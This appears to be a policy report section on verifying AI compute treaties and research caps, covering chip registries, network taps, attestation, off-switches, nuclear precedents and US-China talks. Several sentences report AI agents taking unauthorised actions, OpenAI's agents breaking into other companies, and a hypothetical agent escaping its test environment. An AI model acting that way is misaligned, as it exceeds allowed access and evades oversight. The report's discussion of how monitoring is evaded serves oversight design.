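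That result depends on the checks failing for different reasons. If the state trains in a hidden building with no taps or sensors, the only chance of detection is the 20% chance of a whistleblower. Extra checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the three has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm against an honest state, the chance of at least one is 14%.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, divide verification into four tasks. For declared work, the verifier has to confirm that models and their outputs came about as the developer says, and that the models have the required properties, such as a certain test result. For undeclared work, it has to account for all the computing in known data centres and rule out hidden ones. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence:

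| Layer | What it would do | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Record and sign what the chip ran | Gives the most detailed view | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare the data chips exchange with the declared work | Can fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
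| Analogue sensors | Check that declared work adds up to a site's total computing | Can fit existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted clusters for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Almost ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie successfully |
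| National intelligence | Gather evidence by spying | May need no consent | Third parties struggle to check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own. That seems optimistic for taps and sensors, because somebody has to install them in a building the verifier already knows about. The personnel layers can reach hidden sites and need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect states could probably evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

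### What to build first

Scher and Thiergart would first locate the chips, then exclude facilities that are too small or unsuitable for large training runs, and check the rest. They prefer tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many small sites act as one.

Harack and colleagues put more emphasis on equipment for checking computations. One of their schemes needs simple verification hardware inside data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where they can analyse secret data without exposing it. They assume that distributed training works with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that even military and intelligence uses of AI may need checking. Under these assumptions, inspection by people alone is less attractive, because few intelligence agencies would let a rival's inspectors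 read their files.

Harack and colleagues also consider agreements that impose no restrictions, such as a deal to pool chips or money for a shared project. States could already verify such a deal, since the members of a joint institution can see how it uses these resources. By contrast, detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years of serious work.

Most proposals include some version of both approaches. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven included on-site inspectors, seven included a chip location registry, and only three included rerunning declared work. Counting chips mainly requires inspectors and access to records, while building taps and trusted clusters requires engineers, so both can start now and the difference in priorities matters less than it seems. If only one could start now, it should be counting, because the stock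 of chips keeps growing and engineers cannot fit devices to chips that nobody can find.

### A training cap between two states

Suppose the United States and China forbid training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but let data centres keep serving customers. Each declares a million H100-equivalents, of which 900,000 serve customers and 100,000 do permitted training. Each would need evidence for four claims:

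| Claim | Devices | What the rival learns | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every large cluster is on the list | Registry, factory records, inspections | Number and location of chips | Small or well-hidden sites |
| Serving sites run only approved models | Taps, replay on a secure cluster, memory wipes | Hashes, traffic volumes, whether samples match | Work that fits within the measurement error |
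| Separate groups of chips do not train together | Bandwidth limits, taps between groups | Layout of the network | Training methods that need little communication |
| Permitted runs stay below the cap | Training transcripts and snapshots, checked on a trusted cluster | Whether each run complied | No method has checked a complete frontier run |

Measurement error is a serious problem at the serving sites. If the verifier could account for 95% of their computing, which nobody has yet robustly demonstrated, the other 5% would be equivalent to 45,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in six and a half days. That is probably less time than it would take to investigate an alarm. To make the same run take a year, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.9% of the computing. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the risk from unmonitored chips depends on their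 absolute number as well as their share of the total.

The agreement therefore needs a way to keep the leftover computing from adding up. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only enough outside bandwidth for text. On its own, one such group of H100s would need about six years to reach the cap, so a cheater would have to combine many groups. Low-communication training makes this easier, but the taps would still record traffic that customers' questions could not explain. Training by trial and error is harder to catch, because much of its traffic is ordinary text.

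A cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would help more than any of these devices, because the same 45,000 chips would need 21 months to reach it, but it would also let both countries legally train much more capable models.

The training sites need a stopgap until verifiers can check large transcripts. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, after confirming that its code used only permitted methods. This requires no new technology, but inspectors would see the code and could get supervised access to the data, which a trusted cluster is meant to keep secret.

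### A research cap between rival companies

Suppose two American developers each promise to use no more than 20% of their compute for capabilities research. An auditor reads both companies' records and gives each only a few figures about the other.

| Claim | Devices | What the rival learns | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has declared all its compute | Chip registry, cloud companies' invoices | Total compute, if the parties agree to share it | Research by an outside firm |
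| The log is complete and unaltered | Published hashes, comparison with available chip-hours | The hashes and any unresolved discrepancy | Inflated figures for customer work |
| Each job has the right label | Links between jobs, classifiers, code review, interviews | Research share and estimated error | Work with more than one purpose |

The companies already hold most of this evidence. Ansari rates cloud providers' records as a strong fit for domestic regulation but of limited use for a treaty. A domestic auditor can compare a developer's log with its cloud provider's invoices, and a court can punish either company for lying. Under a treaty, the developer, the provider and the court might all answer to the government suspected of cheating.

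Labelling experiments as safety or capabilities work is the weak point, and more hardware would do little to fix it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. It was written for international agreements, but several of the methods should work better within one country. In a sting, for example, an undercover investigator could offer a research manager some unlogged chips. Such methods can catch deliberate cheating, but they cannot establish which label an honestly reported experiment should get.

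A cap on the research share also weakens as companies buy more chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a company that cut its research share from 66% to 20% would return to its original amount of research compute in about ten months. The agreement would have to limit research chip-hours instead, or lower the permitted share on a schedule.

Small violations may speed up progress by less than the extra compute suggests. Gan also assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress at a given level of capability. Under this assumption, a company that reported a 15% share but really used 21% would use 40% more research compute than promised but advance only about 18% faster. However, an unusually productive line of research could give a company that cheats a much larger advantage.

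### Which parts are ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-level scale. Several appear twice below because their versions differ in maturity. The last column adjusts the ratings for other 2026 work described in earlier sections.

| Ansari's rating | Mechanisms | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud records; job classifiers for cooperative users; coarse power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspection; suspending cloud customers; export controls; reporting rules for large training runs | Add location software for cooperative owners |
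| Near-term, with engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers; classifiers that resist evasion; location checks; chip registries; commercial attestation; limits on cluster size; full supply-chain controls | Add network taps with replay, proofs for small training jobs and attested jobs for commercial customers |
| Needs research and development | Operation counters on chips; attested jobs; proof of training; FlexHEG; attestation that resists states; off-switches; remote disabling; hardware licences | No change for use against states |
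| Speculative | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs; bandwidth limits built into chips | No change |

Location software deserves a higher rating than on Ansari's list because Nvidia now requires overseas neoclouds to use it. Proof of training deserves a higher rating only for small jobs, since the largest model in this year's experiments had 14 billion weights. Network taps with replay are missing from the list but deserve a near-term rating now that two pilots are under way.

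Attestation has become more capable but less trustworthy. Ansari wrote that protected mode did not yet support jobs that run across several AI chips, whereas Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks protect 72 chips at once. But Chuang and colleagues forged attestations, which confirms that the rating for use against states should not change.

These changes don't overturn Ansari's main finding that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are mostly the least mature. Operation counters, proof of training, FlexHEG and off-switches all still need research. Physical inspection and supply-chain controls are the exceptions.

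### How long the rest would take

Using figures from *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), Ansari estimates that the on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take 4 more years before enough chips have them. If serious work began in January 2027, protected chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari also estimates that chip manufacturing may remain concentrated enough to impose such mechanisms until between 2032 and 2036. If it remains so only until 2032, even the fastest schedule is slightly too slow.

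Scher and colleagues use the same 2024 report but reach a faster schedule. They assume it would take 2 to 5 years to develop mechanisms that could deter a capable state with a lot to lose if caught, though less secure versions could be available in months. They expect retrofitting existing chips to take another 1 to 2 years if inspectors are already tracking them, for a total of 3 to 7 years. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one version of FlexHEG, which they think engineers could design and test in less than two years before retrofitting it.

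Much of the disagreement is about whether to wait for new chips or add devices to old ones. Retrofitting is probably the better choice for an agreement needed this decade, although added hardware is easier to attack. The network taps in the current pilots don't require changing the chip, which makes their advocates' timeline of one or two years plausible.

All of these schedules assume serious effort, and until recently there was little. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the on-chip mechanisms in the year after the 2024 report. The field is small but growing. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of about 40 people that set out to produce roadmaps for treaty verification. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a May event on checking AI systems without unrestricted access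 to them.

### Gathering the chips and switching them off

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that could begin without waiting for any of this:

1. Within 120 days, each country moves every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site and gives the other parties a register of its chips.
2. Sites must be open to physical inspection, for example within 12 hours' travel of an international airport.
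3. A country gives 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors may watch the move.
4. Inspectors, cameras and sensors monitor how the chips are used.
5. If the inspectors cannot establish that chips are doing permitted work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off.

The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues expect countries to find large data centres within days or weeks, but they think sites with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and countries might have to build more space to house the chips they gather. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

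Inspection is much more manageable when chips are gathered into fewer, larger sites. The world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would fill about 2,000 sites of 10,000 chips each, but only about 200 sites of 100,000. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. If the United States and China each kept one inspector at each of the 200 sites around the clock, with five people sharing each post, they would need about 2,000 inspectors in total.

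Proving that a chip is off is far easier than proving what it is computing. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts when running, so inspectors with a power meter and a few cameras would soon notice if someone turned them back on. The inspectors would learn nothing about the owner's models or customers.

The fallback is much weaker against a country that withdraws openly. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the country must hand over or disable its large clusters, but a government determined to race could expel the inspectors and restart its chips the same day. A site with 100,000 H100s would then reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about three days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and dismantling their supply chain might lengthen this delay to a decade or more. They would keep the chips because existing AI services are valuable. They mention joint off-switches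 as an option but don't include them in the terms for withdrawal.

Switching off every chip would also be extremely expensive, so the draft lets approved models keep running where inspectors can check them. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable partly because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. Less than a year later, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for help because they expected AI to do much of that research. If the signatories are right, inspectors would have to check what approved models are working on as well as which models are running. Scher and colleagues warn that such checks might be impossible as models improve, and under their rule the chips would then have to stay off.

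## Whether rivals would accept the devices and act on the results

A verification device is useless until the party it would check agrees to install it. A government offered a rival's equipment mainly fears that it will spy on them and that the rival will use the equipment to switch off the government's chips. China raised both fears in 2025 about a chip already on sale.

### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The Trump administration had let sales resume about two weeks earlier. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulators cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts who believed that Nvidia could already track, locate and remotely disable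 its chips. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is typically not a penalty under Chinese law. Still, this one gave Chinese companies a reason to hesitate before buying.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against built-in controls in general, because a kill switch is a single point of failure that hackers could exploit and buyers who know about it will stop trusting American technology. Nvidia accepts optional software that the owner controls, but compares a hardwired switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

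The evidence suggests that Nvidia's chips had no remote shutdown function. The regulators published no technical proof of one, and nine months later Ansari still classed off-switches as ideas without working prototypes. But China had one good reason for suspicion, because only Nvidia can sign firmware for its chips. Nvidia, or a government that could compel it, might therefore add such a function in a later update.

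Chip tracking has moved towards what China feared. Nvidia now requires overseas cloud providers to run its location software, which used to be largely optional. It is also creating the post of vice president of global intelligence to lead a national security team, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Nvidia will send inspectors to check sites in person, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. These measures are not secret backdoors, because the owners know about them, but they show how quickly an optional feature can become a condition of sale.

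A treaty could avoid part of this problem by separating measurement from control. A network tap or a current probe can supply evidence without being able to stop a chip, and inspectors from both sides can take it apart. The same rules would also have to apply in both countries, unlike those in the Chip Security Act.

### Who should hold an off-switch

Nvidia supports its case with the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. The government kept a copy of each chip's key so that it could read messages, and split the copy between two agencies to prevent abuse. A year later, a researcher found that users could get around the system through a flaw that splitting the key did not address. The chip checked a 16-bit code to confirm that the government could recover the key, and a computer could find an acceptable fake by trying the 65,536 possibilities.

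Sharing the keys to an off-switch between rivals also creates problems. If both countries must sign an order to shut chips down, the country that broke the agreement will refuse to sign. If both must sign a licence to keep chips running, either can shut down the other's data centres by withholding its signature, even if nobody has cheated. The United States has more AI chips than China, so it might well be the one to reject a shared licence.

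Suppose a licence needs three of five signatures, with the United States and China holding two keys each and a neutral international body holding one. Neither country alone could then stop the other's chips, but the international body would decide every dispute, so both governments would have strong reasons to put pressure on its staff or steal its key.

Shorter licences limit how much computing a country could do after breaking the agreement. If renewal were refused with a week left, 100,000 H100s could still perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, compared with about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> with 90 days left. But with short licences, a mistaken refusal would interrupt hospitals and banks within days. One compromise is to stagger ten-week licences so that a tenth expire each week. A refusal would then take effect gradually and leave time for talks, but the country could still do about five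 weeks' worth of full-speed computing.

Shared keys can stop one government from acting alone, but rivals would still have to agree on when a shutdown is justified. Governments will probably accept devices that only measure long before they accept devices that can trigger a shutdown.

### How nuclear inspectors protected secrets

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar conflict between checking and secrecy. The radiation from a warhead can confirm that it contains weapons-grade plutonium, but a detailed measurement also reveals how the warhead works. Engineers built the information barrier, a sealed box that contains a detector and a simple computer. The computer compares the measurement with agreed limits, such as a limit on the ratio of two forms of plutonium, and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

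The host worries that such a box stores the measurements, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged the light to turn green. Joint design helps with both concerns, and Britain and Norway built an information barrier together in a project that began in 2007. As a further safeguard, the host can supply ten identical boxes, and the inspector can pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. A host that rigged one box would have a 10% chance of getting away with it, and a host that rigged several would almost certainly be caught.

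This method would work for optical splitters and simple network taps, which are cheap and easy to examine, but poorly for AI chips, because an examiner may miss a malicious circuit among billions of transistors. The nuclear precedent is also incomplete, since no treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that an object is a real warhead.

Joint experiments can settle disputes that negotiation cannot. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. American officials later cited earthquake sensor readings to accuse the Soviet Union of probable violations. But the rock beneath the Soviet test site carries seismic waves better than the rock beneath Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada made Soviet explosions look larger than they were.

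In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk a month later. They estimated each explosion's size partly from how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb. The two governments signed detailed verification rules in 1990, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they had signed in 1974, came into force that year.

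An AI version would be much cheaper. Each side could bring its own tap to a data centre in the other country, where the host would run 1,000 jobs on a public model and secretly leave 50 off the declared list. The visitors would report which jobs they thought were missing. Both sides would learn the device's error rates before either had accused the other of anything, and without exposing a valuable model.

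The START treaties, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, relied on counting and sampling. Under New START, in force from 2011, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could pick one missile at a base and count the warheads on it while covers hid their shape. A treaty can therefore work without showing inspectors everything, but inspectors can lose their access. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

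Amodo argues that verification technology made nuclear cooperation possible and could do the same for AI. Harack and colleagues similarly say that new ways of checking missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. These arguments have some merit, but the history of the test limit suggests that better instruments were not enough. The joint experiment took place only after relations had improved, and it then gave two willing governments a way to get past a technical dispute.

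### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Enriching uranium leaves particles that are very hard to clean up. In 2003, inspectors still found traces of enriched uranium in samples from Kalaye Electric, a Tehran workshop that Iran had renovated after delaying their visit. A chip used for a forbidden training run carries no such residue once its owner has overwritten the memory, and it looks the same as a chip used to answer customers' queries.

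Inspectors can also weigh plutonium and compare the total with what a reactor should have produced. Computing leaves no such material to measure, so a verifier has to record it as it happens. Harack and colleagues conclude that spying and satellites have limited use for checking computations, because states cannot reliably see in detail what another state's computers are doing.

Computing is easier to verify than a bomb test in one respect, because a verifier can repeat it. Hashes and taps create a record to compare with the repeated run, but only for work done after the equipment is installed. Governments would therefore have to start recording well before they needed the evidence.

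*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) draws cautiously optimistic lessons for AI from a review of three types of nuclear agreement. It concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control managed successfully. States would need affordable and secure ways to check hardware without revealing secrets. They would also need to start an incomplete system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. Chip counts would be a natural start.

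### What Chinese and Western researchers propose together

Some of the preparation has begun outside government. On 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues, 12 Chinese and Western researchers, published a paper on how the two countries might verify AI commitments. It draws on past cooperation and discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches.

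Most of the methods described so far fit one of these headings. Resident inspectors, interviews and audits of records are forms of oversight. Zero-knowledge proofs count as proof because they provide mathematical evidence about a computation. Chip registries, network taps and power sensors depend on the infrastructure that does the computing. The rivals have to trust something different in each approach (inspectors, mathematics or equipment), so a weakness in one need not undermine the others.

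The paper also considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and the researchers want more testing and more contact with public authorities and industry. They present the work as preparation for more capable AI, which may require more ambitious measures.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that joint research could advance harmful capabilities, expose sensitive information or let one side tamper with what they build together. They consider verification one of the more suitable areas for cooperation. That seems right for a tap, since a rival would learn little from its design about how to build a better model. Tampering is the larger concern, so each side should build its own copy from a public design and try to break the other's.

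Interest in verification extends beyond the West. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University published *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) after British tests recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents. But scholars can agree on principles without committing their governments to opening data centres to inspection.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments have moved more slowly. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials first met in Geneva the following year, as Lawfare described. In November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A new dialogue came out of the Beijing summit in May 2026. Beijing announced it as a formal outcome, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found no matching statement from Washington.

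On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that he described it as a communication channel rather than a treaty. The US kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen that issue. Beijing did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal, but by the end of the month the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for incidents.

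Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen to keep humans in charge of major military decisions that involve AI. Neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

| Step | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Only whether officials attend |
| Incident alerts | Sometimes the truth of an alert, but rarely a failure to send one |
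| Human control of major military decisions | Not with any device now available |

An incident is easiest to check when it affects outsiders. When OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July, those companies could have reported it even if OpenAI had kept quiet. If an agent escaped its test environment but stayed inside the developer's network, a rival government would probably not find out. The Shenzhen promise is even harder to check, because a weapon that needs an officer's approval may use the same hardware as one that doesn't, and its owner could change the software after an inspection to remove the approval step.

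The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible now, and recommends that each country improve AI safety separately. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe mistrust as an obstacle, although experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. But Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The brakes are the difficult part, for the same reasons as a shared off-switch.

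War on the Rocks examines an intermediate step in which each country would declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it. The step would impose no caps. It could appeal to both governments if they expect development to continue, fear surprise more than they value secrecy, and doubt that a small lead would last. A government that expected a lead to bring permanent dominance would rather hide its largest run than declare it.

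The United States could offer to relax its export controls and let China buy more chips, on condition that the chips went to declared sites with agreed monitoring. China would gain computing power by accepting verification, and the United States would know where the chips were. Congress is moving towards tighter restrictions, so such a trade looks unlikely soon.

### What happens after an alarm

Even a good device will produce alarms that mean little by themselves. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a country is cheating, that a check catches cheating 40% of the time, and that it wrongly accuses an honest country 10% of the time. After one alarm, the chance that the country is cheating is

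(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 17%.

A second alarm from an independent check raises the probability that the rival is cheating to 46%, and a third raises it to 77%. A government that retaliated after the first alarm would usually punish an honest rival, but if it waited for all three it might act too late.

Devices that both sides have tested would at least give them the same evidence to argue about. Intelligence agencies often cannot show their proof without revealing its source, but both governments can see a failed replay on a shared secure cluster. They would still need a forum where they could discuss the failure quickly. New START's consultative commission normally met twice a year, which would be far too infrequent for AI.

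An agreement could set out responses in advance, so that a small problem doesn't force a choice between doing nothing and resuming the race. For example:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| One failed check | The prover explains it and supplies the relevant records within a day |
| Repeated failures, or no explanation | Inspectors visit within two days, and the affected chips stay off meanwhile |
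| A confirmed small breach | The prover gives up future computing worth more than it gained |
| A confirmed large or hidden training run | The rival may suspend its own limits, and chip suppliers stop deliveries |

The penalty for a small breach has to account for breaches that go undetected. If a verifier catches 40% of them and the cheat keeps what it gained, the penalty must be worth at least 2.5 times the gain. Chip-hours are a convenient unit for setting the penalty, although a chip-hour spent on a breakthrough is worth far more than one spent serving customers.

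A large breach is difficult to undo. The 1987 missile treaty required the destruction of 2,692 missiles, which inspectors could watch, but a country could delete a forbidden AI model in front of inspectors and still keep a copy on a portable drive.

Governments have also been slow to act on violations they could see. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The United States considered it a breach of the treaty on missile defences, but the Soviet Union did not admit this until 1989. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of breaking the 1987 missile treaty. Russia denied it and kept the missile, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Both disputes lasted five years or more, whereas Gan's model of an AI pause allows a few months.

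The victim may delay its response because it has other business with the cheat, doubts its own evidence or fears that responding will destroy an agreement it still values. Wasil and colleagues studied past violations of agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and export controls, and they include effective enforcement among their lessons for AI. Nuclear violations are usually referred to the UN Security Council, but this would not provide effective enforcement against the United States or China, because both have a veto. They would have to enforce an agreement against each other, so the agreed schedule of responses matters more than the choice of institution.

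### Antitrust and trade secrets

American AI companies could ask a court to enforce a contract between them, but a contract to slow AI development might be illegal. US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law specifically lists agreements that limit technical development among those it prohibits. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to cap their research could fall under both prohibitions.

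Good intentions may not be a defence under competition law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Court left it to Congress to decide whether competition was too dangerous in a particular industry. Regulators have also acted against agreements to slow technology. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond the legal minimum. The carmakers' cases concerned technology that protected the public, whereas an AI cap would hold back technology its supporters consider dangerous. A company's lawyers would still not want to rely on that difference.

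The safest solution is for a government to impose the limit. Congress could pass a research cap or an antitrust exemption for agreements that meet set conditions. The Defense Production Act also lets companies claim an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government has approved and supervises. Building verification tools together carries less risk than agreeing to use them to limit research, because US law treats joint research projects more leniently. Companies can therefore start developing the tools before the remaining legal questions are settled.

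Exchanging the evidence could also reveal a company's current research spending to its rival, which could then adjust its own prices and investments. This is one reason antitrust authorities watch such exchanges. An auditor could act as a human information barrier and report only whether each company had stayed under its cap. But the rivals want to see the exact research share, so they would have to decide how much precision they need.

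Auditors would also see code and research plans. Companies can share trade secrets under a confidentiality agreement without losing legal protection, but an auditor who later joined a competitor would still know what he had read. Contracts can require a waiting period before such a move, though some states, including California, restrict such terms.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, which required neither company to reveal its research. In 2026, they nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A research cap would require access to internal jobs and unreleased models, a much larger concession than the stress-testing the companies failed to agree on.
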